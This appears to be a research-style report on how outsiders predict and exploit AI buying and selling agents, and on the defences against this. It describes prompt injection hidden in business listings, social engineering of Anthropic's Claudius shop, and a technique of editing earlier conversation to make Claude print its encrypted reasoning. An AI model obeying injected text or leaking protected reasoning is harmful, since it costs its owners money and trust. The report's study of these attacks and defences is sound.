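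The same study tested several kinds of manipulation. Some businesses claimed fake awards, invented reviews or warned of food poisoning at their competitors. Others used prompt injection, hiding text in their descriptions that looked like instructions from the system running the customer's agent. Prompt injection often diverted all payments to the dishonest business when the agent ran on GPT-4o or one of two small open models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted practically every manipulation, but it was still easy to predict because, like some other models, it accepted the first proposal every time in some tests.

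### A stronger negotiator

In a real market, some agents may do better simply because they run on better models. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which Claude models traded the belongings of 69 employees. Claude first interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. The agents then wrote listings, haggled and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, all without human involvement. The employees exchanged the goods afterwards.

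The company also ran three parallel versions of the market that didn't lead to real exchanges. In two of the four versions, each employee had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are substantial given the median price of $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 for it when Haiku was.

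This advantage came from negotiating ability, and the experiment didn't test whether Opus predicted Haiku's replies. Instructions on how to bargain mattered much less. Employees who told their agents to bargain aggressively didn't get significantly better prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices they had also requested. An outsider would therefore probably gain little from discovering such instructions.

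The employees mostly didn't notice the difference. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 employees who had each model once in the mixed markets, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. If a seller used accurate forecasts to take a few extra dollars from an agent in each deal, the agent's owner might not notice either.

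### Customers who learned a shopkeeper's habits

The best-known losses by a language model running a real shop came from customers asking for favours. In 2025 Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office under the name Claudius. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office chat system. Employees persuaded it to issue many discount codes, and others then used those codes to argue down prices it had already quoted. It also gave away some goods, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube.

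Most of this was persuasion rather than prediction. A persuader supplies arguments or claims to change the agent's decision, and someone who uses prompt injection supplies fake instructions. A predictor works out what the agent will do anyway and chooses a profitable offer or time to act. The difference is clearest when the outsider's move contains no argument, false claim or instruction, as when a business replies first. The two often overlap. For example, a customer who has watched colleagues get discounts can predict that asking for one will work.

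The sales of metal cubes came closer to a case of prediction. Claudius quoted prices for the cubes without checking what they cost, and sold many at a loss. Anyone who noticed this could profit by placing an ordinary order. Claudius also kept its habit of giving discounts after an employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made no sense when almost all the customers were staff. It agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

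Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which the company used newer Claude models and made Claudius look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price. It also added a second AI agent, Seymour Cash, as a manager who had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But the manager tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which also cost the shop money.

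The manager refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many. A customer who always predicted approval would have been right about 89% of the time. Customers lost almost nothing when refused, so the break-even accuracy was close to zero.

The company thinks that better prompts and procedures helped, but the employees had also grown tired of asking for discounts and moved on to other tricks. Some tried to buy gold bars below the market price. One proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The manager agreed to $0.65 a pound for 400 pounds, a mid-range estimate from a quick search of suppliers. If the market price changed, one side would pay the other the difference. Someone who knew the onion market better could have made money from this with an honest offer. The deal fell through only because a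 colleague pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures.

Anthropic also let reporters at The Wall Street Journal try to outwit the shopkeeper, and they found ways to get free goods. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025) puts the losses from the vending machines in offices and newsrooms at more than $1,000 and attributes them to social engineering (manipulating a target through conversation). These customers were invited to cause trouble, so we can't infer from their success how often ordinary customers would try. The stakes are growing, though, as Andon Labs now has AI agents running whole shops and cafés and hiring the human staff (Fortune, 2026).

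### The traders who learned Timber Hill's rule

The clearest case of profit from prediction involves a program much simpler than a language model. In late 2007 and early 2008, two Norwegian day traders who worked separately and didn't know each other noticed the same odd pattern on the Oslo stock exchange. Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case* identifies them as Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby.

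The program belonged to Timber Hill, a firm that offered to buy and sell certain shares all day and earned the difference between its two prices. The program raised both prices by the same rule whenever someone bought shares from it, however few, and lowered them whenever someone sold shares to it. According to *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012), a judgment of Norway's Supreme Court (Norges Høyesterett), the traders used this by buying a large block of shares at the normal price, making a series of small purchases to push the price up, and then selling everything back to Timber Hill.

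Suppose, with invented numbers, that the program sells at 100 kroner, buys at 99, and moves both prices by half a krone after each trade. A trader buys 1,000 shares at 100, then makes eight purchases of ten shares each at prices rising from 100.5 to 104. The small purchases cost more per share, but they raise the price at which the trader can sell the whole block. The shares cost 108,180 kroner in total, and the program now buys at 103.5. If the trader sells half of the 1,080 shares at that price and half at 103, they receive 111,510 kroner, a profit of 3,330.

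Prosecutors charged one trader with doing this 42 times and the other 30 times. The two gained 243,000 and 156,442 kroner before brokers' fees, an average of about 5,500 kroner per episode. Together, the gains were worth roughly $75,000 at the time. The traders occasionally lost money because another buyer or seller could move the price before they finished, so they chose shares that few people traded and completed the whole sequence within minutes. The judgment doesn't include how often they lost money.

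The case was legally difficult because the traders told no lies and placed only genuine orders, but they moved the price with their own small purchases rather than only forecasting it. A district court gave both men suspended prison sentences in 2010 and ordered them to hand over a total of 270,000 kroner. An appeal court acquitted them in 2011, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal in May 2012.

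Judge Webster, who wrote the leading opinion, thought the trades fell within the wording of the ban on market manipulation, because they gave misleading signals and created an artificial price. But she held that the law wasn't meant to punish everything its wording covers. The traders had acted openly and given no false information, other people in the market considered the practice acceptable, and it did the market little harm. It may even have helped, because Timber Hill stopped changing its prices so crudely. She added that a firm might sensibly accept such losses as part of the cost of automated trading, and she found it troubling to use criminal law to stop other investors from adapting to a program.

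She reached this conclusion with some doubt. Judge Tønder agreed that the trades met the definition of manipulation but disagreed that they could still be lawful. The rules came from a 2003 EU directive that the EU has since replaced, so the acquittal isn't a reliable guide to what a European court would decide today.

### The bait for Ethereum's trading bots

In April 2023 two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, took about $25 million in 12 seconds from people who used bots to trade on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network. The bots predicted price rises by monitoring large purchases that the network hadn't yet processed. They bought the same currency just before the price rose and sold it just afterwards.

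The brothers offered the bots a purchase of this kind as bait. DL News' *Court dispatch* summarises the prosecution's account of what followed. After the bots placed their orders, the brothers used an invalid digital signature to make a program called MEV-Boost reveal those orders. They then replaced their own purchase with a sale, so the bots bought from the brothers.

The bots followed fixed rules, so the brothers could safely expect them to take the bait. But to make the $25 million, the brothers also needed a flaw in separate software that let them see the orders and change the transaction in time.

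Prosecutors charged the brothers in May 2024 with wire fraud and other crimes. Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025) reported that the jury couldn't agree after a three-week trial and the judge declared a mistrial. On November 16, 2026, the judge, Jessica Clarke, acquitted them. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, she ruled that prosecutors hadn't shown the brothers made any material misrepresentation, which the fraud charges required.

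The ruling doesn't make it generally legal to bait a trading program. Clarke said she wasn't deciding whether the conduct was right or whether it broke laws that prosecutors hadn't charged. She also noted that the trades didn't take place on a regulated market with rules against such conduct. The Norwegian and American acquittals both relied partly on the absence of false statements. That reasoning would help a seller who merely anticipates a buying agent's reply more than a customer who invents a story to get a discount. Neither case involved a language model.

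### Why the known cases are a poor sample

People could easily learn how these systems behaved because they could observe or test them repeatedly. Timber Hill's program responded to each purchase in the same way, so the traders could test their theory with a few shares before risking more. Ethereum's public record let anyone study the bots' past behavior. Claudius's customers shared a chat system and could try again after a refusal.

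The outsiders also found out quickly whether their predictions were right. The Oslo traders saw the new price as soon as each order went through, while a seller negotiating over industrial machines might wait weeks for one answer. Because the targets acted automatically, nobody at Timber Hill or among the bots' owners had to approve the losing trades, which a limit on losses or a human check might have stopped.

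We know about these cases because someone noticed them. The Oslo traders set off automatic alarms at the exchange, and one day their trades in a shipping company's shares caused such large price swings that the exchange suspended trading. The brothers' victims lost $25 million, which was too much to overlook. Anthropic published its shopkeeper's failures because finding them was part of the experiment. People who tried to predict an agent and failed would have had no reason to tell anyone, so we can learn very little from the known cases about how often such attempts succeed.

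Successful attempts can also stay hidden, particularly when each gain is small. A seller who used bargaining forecasts to gain $2.45 per deal, the amount Opus saved as a buyer, would make an extra $24,500 over 10,000 deals. No single price would look suspicious, and buyers would probably consider each one fair. Two traders who didn't know each other found Timber Hill's weakness within a few months of each other, which suggests that it wasn't very hard to spot. Others may have found it too and traded less conspicuously.

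## Can a provider stop outsiders from learning how its model behaves?

Outsiders could easily learn how Timber Hill's program and Anthropic's shopkeeper behaved because they could test them repeatedly. A provider, the company that runs a language model and sells access to it, can make such testing harder by restricting who queries the model, looking for suspicious questions, or withholding part of each answer. Providers built most of these defences to stop rivals from training on millions of answers, as in the distillation campaigns of 2026, but a seller who wants to forecast a single buying agent needs far fewer answers.

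### Account checks and rate limits

A rate limit caps the number of queries an account can send in a given time. Copying GPT-5.4's judging took 600 queries, so a limit of 20 a day would have stretched the work to a month. But an outsider with ten accounts would have finished in three days. The limit would also make the service unusable for a company that legitimately needs a model to grade thousands of documents a day.

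Identity checks make extra accounts harder to open. In February 2026, Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes most often used to set up fraudulent accounts. Honest students and founders have to pass the same checks. Resellers replaced each banned account with a new one, and one network mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers to make the copying harder to spot.

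Providers now ban accounts in bulk. OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to Webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026). Anthropic has closed some accounts less than two hours after they began an attack, according to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*. That is fast enough to disrupt a campaign that needs millions of answers. But an outsider who sends a query every ten seconds gets 720 answers in two hours, which is more than it took to copy GPT-5.4's judging.

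Providers can also use contracts to restrict outsiders. Since November 20, OpenAI has required companies that resell direct access to its models to get approval first, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The policy also forbids customers to extract protected reasoning or to use the models' answers to build a replacement for the models. Neither ban clearly covers a seller who asks a rented model how it would respond to a price of $5,800.

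### Looking for suspicious queries

Providers also search their traffic for patterns that suggest copying. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning. One such prompt is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that someone is collecting training data.

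*PRADA*, the 2018 paper on copying image classifiers, proposed a statistical test that measures how far each new query is from earlier ones. For ordinary images, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. The artificial images used in the attacks known at the time produced a different pattern, and the test detected all of those attacks. An attacker can add dummy queries to make the distances look normal, but the attack then takes more queries.

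Honest customers often ask the same things as distillers. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, lists the common methods of unauthorised distillation and notes that each has harmless uses. For example, a distiller or a teacher checking a grade may ask a model to explain how it graded an answer.

Even rare false alarms can outnumber the attacks a detector catches. Anthropic says its classifier for detecting attempts to extract reasoning has a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. Suppose the rate is exactly 0.1%, the classifier catches every attempt, and one request in 10,000 is an attempt. Out of 10,000 requests, it would stop one attempt and about ten honest requests.

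A seller who studies a buying agent gives a detector little to find, because the questions can be ordinary offers for ordinary goods.

### Why no detector comes with a guarantee

Ari Karchmer's *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023) examines whether a detector that sees only a customer's queries could be proven to work. Such a detector would force outsiders to send queries that look like an honest customer's, which would protect any model that is hard to learn from such queries. Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no tests, seem to be good candidates because researchers know how to learn them efficiently from well-chosen queries but not from random examples.

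The detector must let honest customers query freely and catch anyone whose queries would reveal the model. Karchmer proved that no efficient detector can do both for small decision trees, provided that a problem called learning parity with noise is as hard as cryptographers believe.

In that problem, someone holds a secret string of bits and publishes many clues about it. Each clue is a random set of positions, labeled odd or even according to how many ones the secret has there. Some labels are wrong. Anyone could solve for the secret with school algebra if all the labels were right, but the errors are believed to make the clues look like coin tosses to anyone with limited computing power. An outsider can use this kind of noise to disguise well-chosen queries as random ones. The provider sees nothing unusual, while the outsider can use the secret to undo the disguise and learn from the answers.

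The theorem rules out only a guarantee, so useful detectors may still exist, and it concerns decision trees rather than language models. Karchmer's result also doesn't cover evidence outside the queries, such as the internet addresses and shared payment methods that Anthropic partly relied on to trace the campaigns of 2026. But a seller may not need to disguise its queries, because a few hundred offers near an agent's price limit are informative and already look honest.

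### Coarser answers

A provider can return only a model's top answer, without its probabilities. This blocks the algebraic method that outsiders used to copy simple models exactly, and similar changes at OpenAI and Google blocked the method that had recovered a layer of their language models. However, honest users also lose the probabilities they rely on to judge how sure a model is.

Making a model's answers less detailed mostly slows outsiders down rather than stopping them. In the earlier example of a simple pricing formula, the seller needed 22 yes-or-no answers instead of three scores. Sun and colleagues copied the AI judges without seeing any probabilities. A buying agent's counterpart already sees only a yes, a no or a counter-offer, so the provider has little detail left to remove.

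### Altering the answers

A provider might instead change its answers so that they still help customers but are less useful for training a copy. Jiang tested nine such defences in *DistillGuard* (March 2026). Qwen3-14B, the model being copied (the "teacher"), answered 10,000 questions on mathematics, coding and general topics. Jiang applied each defence to these answers and trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the result.

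Three of the defences had another model paraphrase the answers, lightly or heavily. Three replaced 5%, 15% or 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones. One removed the reasoning and left only the final answer, and two cut answers off at 512 or 1,024 tokens.

Without any defence, the student solved 67.8% of the mathematics problems and 91.5% of the coding problems, and scored 8.20 out of 10 for conversation. Removing the reasoning cut the mathematics score to 31.4% but didn't lower the coding score, probably because the code shows how to solve the problem. In the other 26 combinations of defence and test, the student kept at least 93% of its undefended score. With the heaviest paraphrasing, it scored slightly higher in mathematics, at 69.4%. With 30% wrong answers, its conversation score fell to 7.63 and its coding score rose to 93.9%.

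Jiang defines the damage to honest users as the share of the teacher's own score that a defence removes. If a provider replaces a random 30% of its answers with wrong ones, customers lose about 30% of the correct answers they would have received. The student's mathematics score fell by at most 3%, so this defence harms customers much more than the copier. Removing the reasoning leaves the final answer intact, but customers can no longer check the working.

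Several features of the test make the results hard to generalise. The copier used the simplest method, asking each question once and training on every answer. A copier who discarded wrong answers would presumably do better. The two models also came from the same family. The student was already capable before training, and Jiang's measure doesn't subtract that initial ability, so a defence could appear to fail even if the student learned nothing from the answers. Mathematics scores may have fallen partly because a student trained on bare answers learns to skip the working. Jiang also measured the students' ability, not how often they made the same choices as the teacher.

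Antidistillation sampling changes the answers token by token as the model writes them. Savani, Trockman and colleagues proposed it in *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025). The provider keeps a small stand-in for the copier's student and makes a second version of it that is slightly worse at the task. If the worse version gives a token a higher probability than the original does, training on that token would probably push a student in the wrong direction. The software gives each token x a probability proportional to

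p(x) × e^(λΔ(x))

where p(x) is the token's usual probability, Δ(x) measures how much more the worse version favours it, and λ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose the model would normally choose between two tokens with probabilities of 60% and 40%, and λΔ is −0.5 for the first and +0.5 for the second. The probabilities become about 36% and 64%. The text can still lead to the right answer, but it takes a route that is bad for a student to imitate.

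A larger λ protects more but makes the model's own answers worse. Savani and colleagues found that students learned less from these answers than from ordinary ones, even when the teacher was about equally accurate in both cases. The method shares a weakness with the attacks that outsiders prepare on surrogates, because it relies on the provider's stand-in resembling a student the provider has never seen. Jiang left methods of this kind for future work, so Jiang's work doesn't put both approaches through the same test.

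Neither approach suits an agent's actual decisions. If a defence changes whether the buying agent accepts $5,800, the firm gets a decision its agent wouldn't otherwise have made. If it changes only the wording, the seller still learns that the agent accepted.

### Hiding the reasoning

In 2026, providers have most strengthened the defences that protect the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI shows users only a summary of this reasoning. Anthropic sends developers an encrypted record of it, which they send back with each new message so that Claude can use its earlier reasoning.

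Distillers got around the encryption because the model itself can read the record. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page for developers, explains that a user could edit the part of the conversation that came before the record and get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning. In the operation that OpenAI described in September, the operators moved encrypted reasoning from one conversation to another and had the model write it out, without breaking the encryption.

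Both companies now tie the reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If someone changes the earlier messages, the newest Claude models return an error, and GPT-6.2 discards the reasoning that came after the change. The rule covers every developer on Claude Fable 5.2, but only accounts opened since August 31 on some slightly older models. The companies also stop older models from reading newer models' reasoning, and use classifiers to catch attempts to extract reasoning. OpenAI also checks the values its models pass to outside tools, because reasoning could leak there.

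This also affects honest developers, who often edit conversations for ordinary reasons, such as shortening a long history or changing the available tools halfway through a task. They now have to redesign their programs or let the model continue without its earlier reasoning, which uses more tokens and can make answers slower and worse. Since September 24, Anthropic has also charged for requests that its more accurate safeguards block, including the few they block by mistake. The company gave up what it calls meaningful revenue by turning away distillers who paid for trillions of tokens.

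Another objection is that hiding a model's reasoning makes oversight harder. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues that users pay for the reasoning and need it to follow what an agent is doing. He concedes that the reasoning isn't always reliable but says it often gives the first sign that an agent has gone wrong. A summary may preserve some of these signs, though a user can't tell what it has left out.

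Both companies have tested how much a student gains from the full reasoning. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes training two copies of the same student on coding and defensive security work, one on full reasoning and the other on summaries. Some comparisons were made after a further round of reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The table gives scores in percent. A large budget is about 520,000 tokens of reasoning by the student, and a small one is about 16,000. The last row comes from Anthropic's test with reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8.

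| Test | Trained on summaries | Trained on full reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, large budget, no reinforcement learning | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro, large budget, no reinforcement learning | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| ExploitBench, large budget, after reinforcement learning | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro, large budget, after reinforcement learning | 30.6 | 38.4 |
| ExploitBench, small budget, after reinforcement learning | 18.0 | 13.6 |
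| SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | 71.8 | 80.4 |

Training on the full reasoning usually helped, sometimes a great deal. But after reinforcement learning, the student model trained on summaries reached 73% to 80% of the score of the one trained on full reasoning with a large budget, and did better with a small one. Hiding the reasoning therefore seems to slow a rival down but not stop it from building a capable model.

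### What the laboratories' figures measure

OpenAI reports that attempts to extract reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. The attackers were six AI models that adapted to the target's responses and had only the information an outside user would have.

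These figures give the chance that one attempt gets hidden reasoning out of the model. At 0.2%, an attacker needs an average of 500 attempts per success. The 16,000 prompts that OpenAI counted over two days in July would yield about 32 successes at that rate, compared with 8,640 at 54%. The 0.2% is also an average across six attackers, so the best one may have succeeded more often. If all six made the same number of attempts and only one succeeded, its rate was 1.2%.

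The model and its safeguards changed together, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects. 日本時事新聞 also notes that OpenAI didn't publish how often the new safeguards stop legitimate requests. This matters because a filter that blocked everything would bring the success rate to zero.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence, from the company's own service rather than a staged test, that distillers now harvest 90% to 99% less data. Reuters, in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), quotes the company as saying that distillers extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, which is the same range.

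Anthropic's figure measures the total amount extracted, so it can reflect closed accounts as well as blocked requests. But Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, so the figure would look better if a new method went undetected. The total would also fall if distillers switched to less protected models, which Anthropic warns they might do. The figure can't be compared with OpenAI's 270-fold reduction, which is in the success rate per attempt.

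Both companies' figures concern hidden reasoning, and an outsider can still collect ordinary answers. The main copies of GPT-5.4's judging used nothing else.

### Watermarks

A watermark may help a provider prove that copying took place, but it doesn't prevent it. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, describes a well-known design. At each step, the software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, then makes the green ones slightly more likely. If half the vocabulary is green, an ordinary text of 200 tokens has about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½), or about 7. A text with 130 green tokens is more than four standard deviations above that average, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

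*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander et al., 2024) showed that a model trained on watermarked text can pick up a faint version of the watermark's preference for certain tokens. A provider could then test a rival's model for that preference. Users barely notice the watermark in most prose, but watermarks are harder to fit into text where only one token is right, such as a price. A copier can weaken the watermark by having another model rewrite the answers before training on them.

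Jiang suggests watermarking for stronger protection, but it offers little against an adversarial predictor. A seller who uses a surrogate to forecast a buying agent has no reason to publish it, so the provider never gets to test it for the watermark. The agent's replies may also be too short to carry a mark. If the watermark favors a "green" half of the vocabulary, a four-token counter-offer will be all green by chance one time in 16.

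### Harder to copy, but harder to predict?

Making a model harder to copy doesn't necessarily make it harder to predict. The provider can't hide whether the firm's agent accepts an offer, because the agent has to tell the seller. Shapira and colleagues' forecaster worked from public records of past games and never saw the target's private reasoning. A business in the simulated market could learn that agents favour the first proposal by noticing which proposals they accepted.

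Seeing a model's reasoning may help outsiders predict its choices. The model trained to copy GPT-5.4's judging matched it more often when it was also trained on GPT-5.4's explanations, but GPT-5.4 gave those explanations on request. OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for hidden reasoning but still answer ordinary requests for an explanation, so outsiders can still get such explanations.

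A seller can also rent the same model and try an offer at $5,500, $5,800 and $6,000, each in a new conversation. Tying the reasoning to its conversation doesn't prevent this, because the seller doesn't need to edit an old conversation.

The new protections do help the firm if a record of its agent's work leaks. The agent's reasoning might include the $6,000 ceiling. On several recent Claude models, only the account that created the reasoning, or a linked account, can use it, so a seller who obtained the encrypted record couldn't get Claude to reveal its contents. But if the ceiling also appears in the visible instructions, the leak still exposes it.

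Other defences can protect an owner by making predictions more expensive. If account checks and query limits doubled the $14,000 the machine seller spent on a surrogate, the seller would need 200 deals instead of 100 to recover the money, even though the forecasts would be just as accurate. This is a stronger deterrent to a seller who expects only a few deals than to one who meets the same agent every day.

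The results from OpenAI, Anthropic and Jiang cover how often extraction succeeds, how much reasoning distillers take and how capable a student becomes, but not how well outsiders can forecast a protected model's choices. A direct test would have forecasters predict the same agent's decisions with the protections on and off, using the same number of past deals or trial queries each time. If the forecasters had only past deals, protecting the reasoning should not affect their accuracy unless it also changed what the agent did.

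## Can an agent be made harder to exploit without becoming less reliable?

A provider's protections can't hide whether an agent accepted an offer. The agent's owner can still make its decisions harder to guess, or arrange its dealings so that outsiders gain little from guessing correctly. Adding randomness makes decisions harder to guess, but it is also one reason agents sometimes fail at tasks they have completed before. Whether making an agent less predictable also makes it less reliable depends on what it is deciding.

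### How reliable agents are now

An agent is reliable if it gets acceptable results every time it does a job, not just on average. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) separates the chance that one attempt succeeds, the chance that at least one of several does, and the chance that all of them do. The chance that all succeed matters most for an agent that works unsupervised, because nobody is there to throw away the bad attempts.

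Two agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly in consistency. One might always succeed at 60% of its jobs and always fail at the rest, while the other has a 60% chance of success at every job. Over eight attempts at each job, the consistent agent succeeds every time on 60% of them and the other on less than 2%. Rabanser and colleagues point out that the consistent agent is much easier to manage, since its owner can learn which jobs not to give it.

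Two tests from September 2026 show how far current agents are from this. *FinancialAuditBench* gave models each auditing task eight times, and *cua-speedrun* had GPT-6 Astra do each of 50 computer tasks five times.

| Test | Model | One attempt succeeds | At least one succeeds | All succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing, eight attempts | Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 87% | 44% |
| Auditing, eight attempts | Claude Fable 5.1 | 66% | 82% | 31% |
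| Auditing, eight attempts | GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 76% | 13% |
| Auditing, eight attempts | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 44% | 18% |
| Computer tasks, five attempts | GPT-6 Astra | 87% | 88% | 84% |

If Opus had the same 69% chance on every auditing task, it would pass all eight attempts only 5% of the time, so it must be fairly steady on many of them. GPT-6 Astra was erratic at auditing but almost perfectly steady at the computer tasks. It was also steadier than Opus at programming. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), Astra earned full marks in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with nine for Opus, even though Opus earned full marks at least once on more tasks (47, compared with 36 for Astra). An owner therefore has to measure reliability on the work the agent will do.

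An agent's total score can stay the same while its results on individual tasks change. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of business tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 480 of 555 tasks in each of two consecutive rounds, but 30 tasks switched between passing and failing. Over three rounds, it passed an average of 86% of the tasks per round, but only 78% of the tasks passed every time.

Some of this inconsistency comes from unclear instructions. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, describe an agent built on GPT-5 that completed about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts but only 36% all ten times. When they rewrote the instructions to state what counted as success, the share of tasks completed three times out of three rose from 45% to 58% for a GPT-5 agent and from 61% to 67% for one using Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rewrites drew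 on the test's scoring rules, so an ordinary owner might gain less. Instructions that define an acceptable result can still leave the agent several ways to reach it.

### One right answer or several

When only one action is acceptable, any variation in what the agent does is an error. Suppose an agent takes the right action 95% of the time instead of always. A forecaster who always predicts the right action is still correct 95% of the time, so the agent is barely harder to predict. But the chance that it gets eight such decisions right in a row falls from 100% to 66%.

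When several actions are acceptable, an agent can become harder to predict without becoming less reliable. If four suppliers offer the same machine on the same terms, the agent can pick one at random. Every purchase is then acceptable, and no forecaster can expect to predict the supplier correctly more than 25% of the time.

Rabanser and colleagues use one score for whether an agent keeps succeeding and others for whether it takes the same steps each time. They accept that some systems should vary, such as a brainstorming tool, which should not produce the same ideas every time. An agent facing an opponent also has reason to vary its steps.

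Most purchases involve both kinds of decision. Reading a specification, adding up a total or checking a budget has one right answer, but there are often several when the agent decides which supplier to approach first, when to order, or whether to reply to an offer today or tomorrow. An owner who wants unpredictability should confine it to the second kind.

### Drawing the choice at random

The most controllable way to make an agent's choices harder to predict is to give it a list of acceptable actions, each with a set probability, and have ordinary software draw one at random. If the highest probability on the list is 40%, nobody without access to the draw can predict the choice more than 40% of the time.

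It is safer for the software to carry out the result of a random draw than to let the model decide whether to use it. Foster found that models with a random-number tool followed stated odds closely but often ignored the tool when they had to choose their own strategy. Yang (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, found something similar in a horse-racing game. Two players each have seven horses of different speeds and race one per round, and picking at random is an equilibrium strategy. Before every move, the program offered each model a random pick. The weaker models mostly ignored it, even when the prompt said that random play was the equilibrium. The stronger ones used it more when told this, but went back to choosing for themselves against weak opponents.

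Randomising doesn't reduce quality if the options are equally good. If one supplier charges $5,000 and another $5,040, choosing by coin flip costs an average of $20 more than always choosing the cheaper one. Finding the right odds is harder. In Foster's game they are determined by the opponent's prizes, but a firm dealing with a stranger may not know what the stranger stands to gain.

Auditors have little work to do. They can check every action on the list in advance, then check that the agent's choices match the odds. With about 190 decisions, they have an 80% chance of telling a 60–40 split from an even one. The software can also compute each draw from a secret key and the number of the deal, so the draws look random to outsiders but an auditor with the key can reproduce them. Foster recommends auditing the frequencies before an agent goes into service, and notes that finding a deviation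 doesn't correct it.

### Raising the temperature

Temperature is a much cruder tool. Foster found that raising it pushed choices towards even odds, whether or not even odds were right. It also affects every token the model writes, including those in copied prices and sums.

The effect of temperature on quality varies unpredictably between models. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* reports that the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of problems at a temperature of 1 and 20.4% at zero, while Devstral 2 did equally well at 0.2 and zero. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed the randomness from three small models by setting the temperature to zero and preventing the server from introducing rounding differences. The share of tasks solved in all three attempts rose from 13% to 18% for one model and from 15% to 21% for another, but fell from 22% to 17% for the third. An owner who changes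 the temperature to confuse a predictor therefore has to retest everything the agent does, because it may have become better or worse at its job.

### Using information the outsider can't see

An agent can also be hard to predict because it has information the outsider lacks. Suppose the buying agent accepts $5,800 only when it has no cheaper quote from another dealer. If it has a cheaper quote half the time and the seller can't tell when, the seller's best guess about the answer is right 50% of the time. The agent still follows the same sensible rule in every deal, and its owner, who can see the quotes, can predict it perfectly. Private information like this can therefore protect the owner without making the agent less reliable.

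The protection fades if the information leaks. Each refusal suggests that the agent has a better offer, and a seller who deals with the agent often may learn how quotes in the market move. The information also has to be relevant, because random text in the context would make the agent's choices vary, but not in a useful way. In Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues' tests, cosmetic changes to the computer's display cut the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed in all three attempts from 61% to 56%.

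Auditors need a record of everything the agent saw, because they can't explain its decisions from the offers and replies alone. Testers have to try the same offer with many different private facts, which takes longer than testing a fixed prompt.

### Changing models or policies

An owner could make an agent harder to predict by sending different decisions to different models, but this works only where the models disagree. If three models would each choose a different supplier and the software picks a model at random, a forecaster who knows what each model would choose is right a third of the time. But if all three accept the first proposal that arrives, as models tended to in Microsoft's simulated market, switching between them gives no protection.

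Rotating between models also lowers average quality when some are weaker than others. An auditor's assistant that rotated evenly between Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra would pass about 60% of the tasks in *FinancialAuditBench*, compared with 69% for Opus alone. The owner can avoid this by always using the best model for tasks with one right answer and rotating only for choices between acceptable options. Testers still have to check three models instead of one, and recheck each when its provider updates it.

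Changing an agent's policy often makes an outsider's records go out of date. Shapira and colleagues' forecasts of replies in bargaining were much better after 16 games than after four, so an owner who changed the policy every four deals might limit a seller to the weaker forecasts. Frequent changes would help much less in the negotiation game, where a stranger could predict an agent nearly as well as someone with records of its past games. Changes also make it harder for an outsider to recover fixed costs. The seller who needed 100 deals to recover the $14,000 cost of a surrogate would be $7,000 short if the policy changed after 50.

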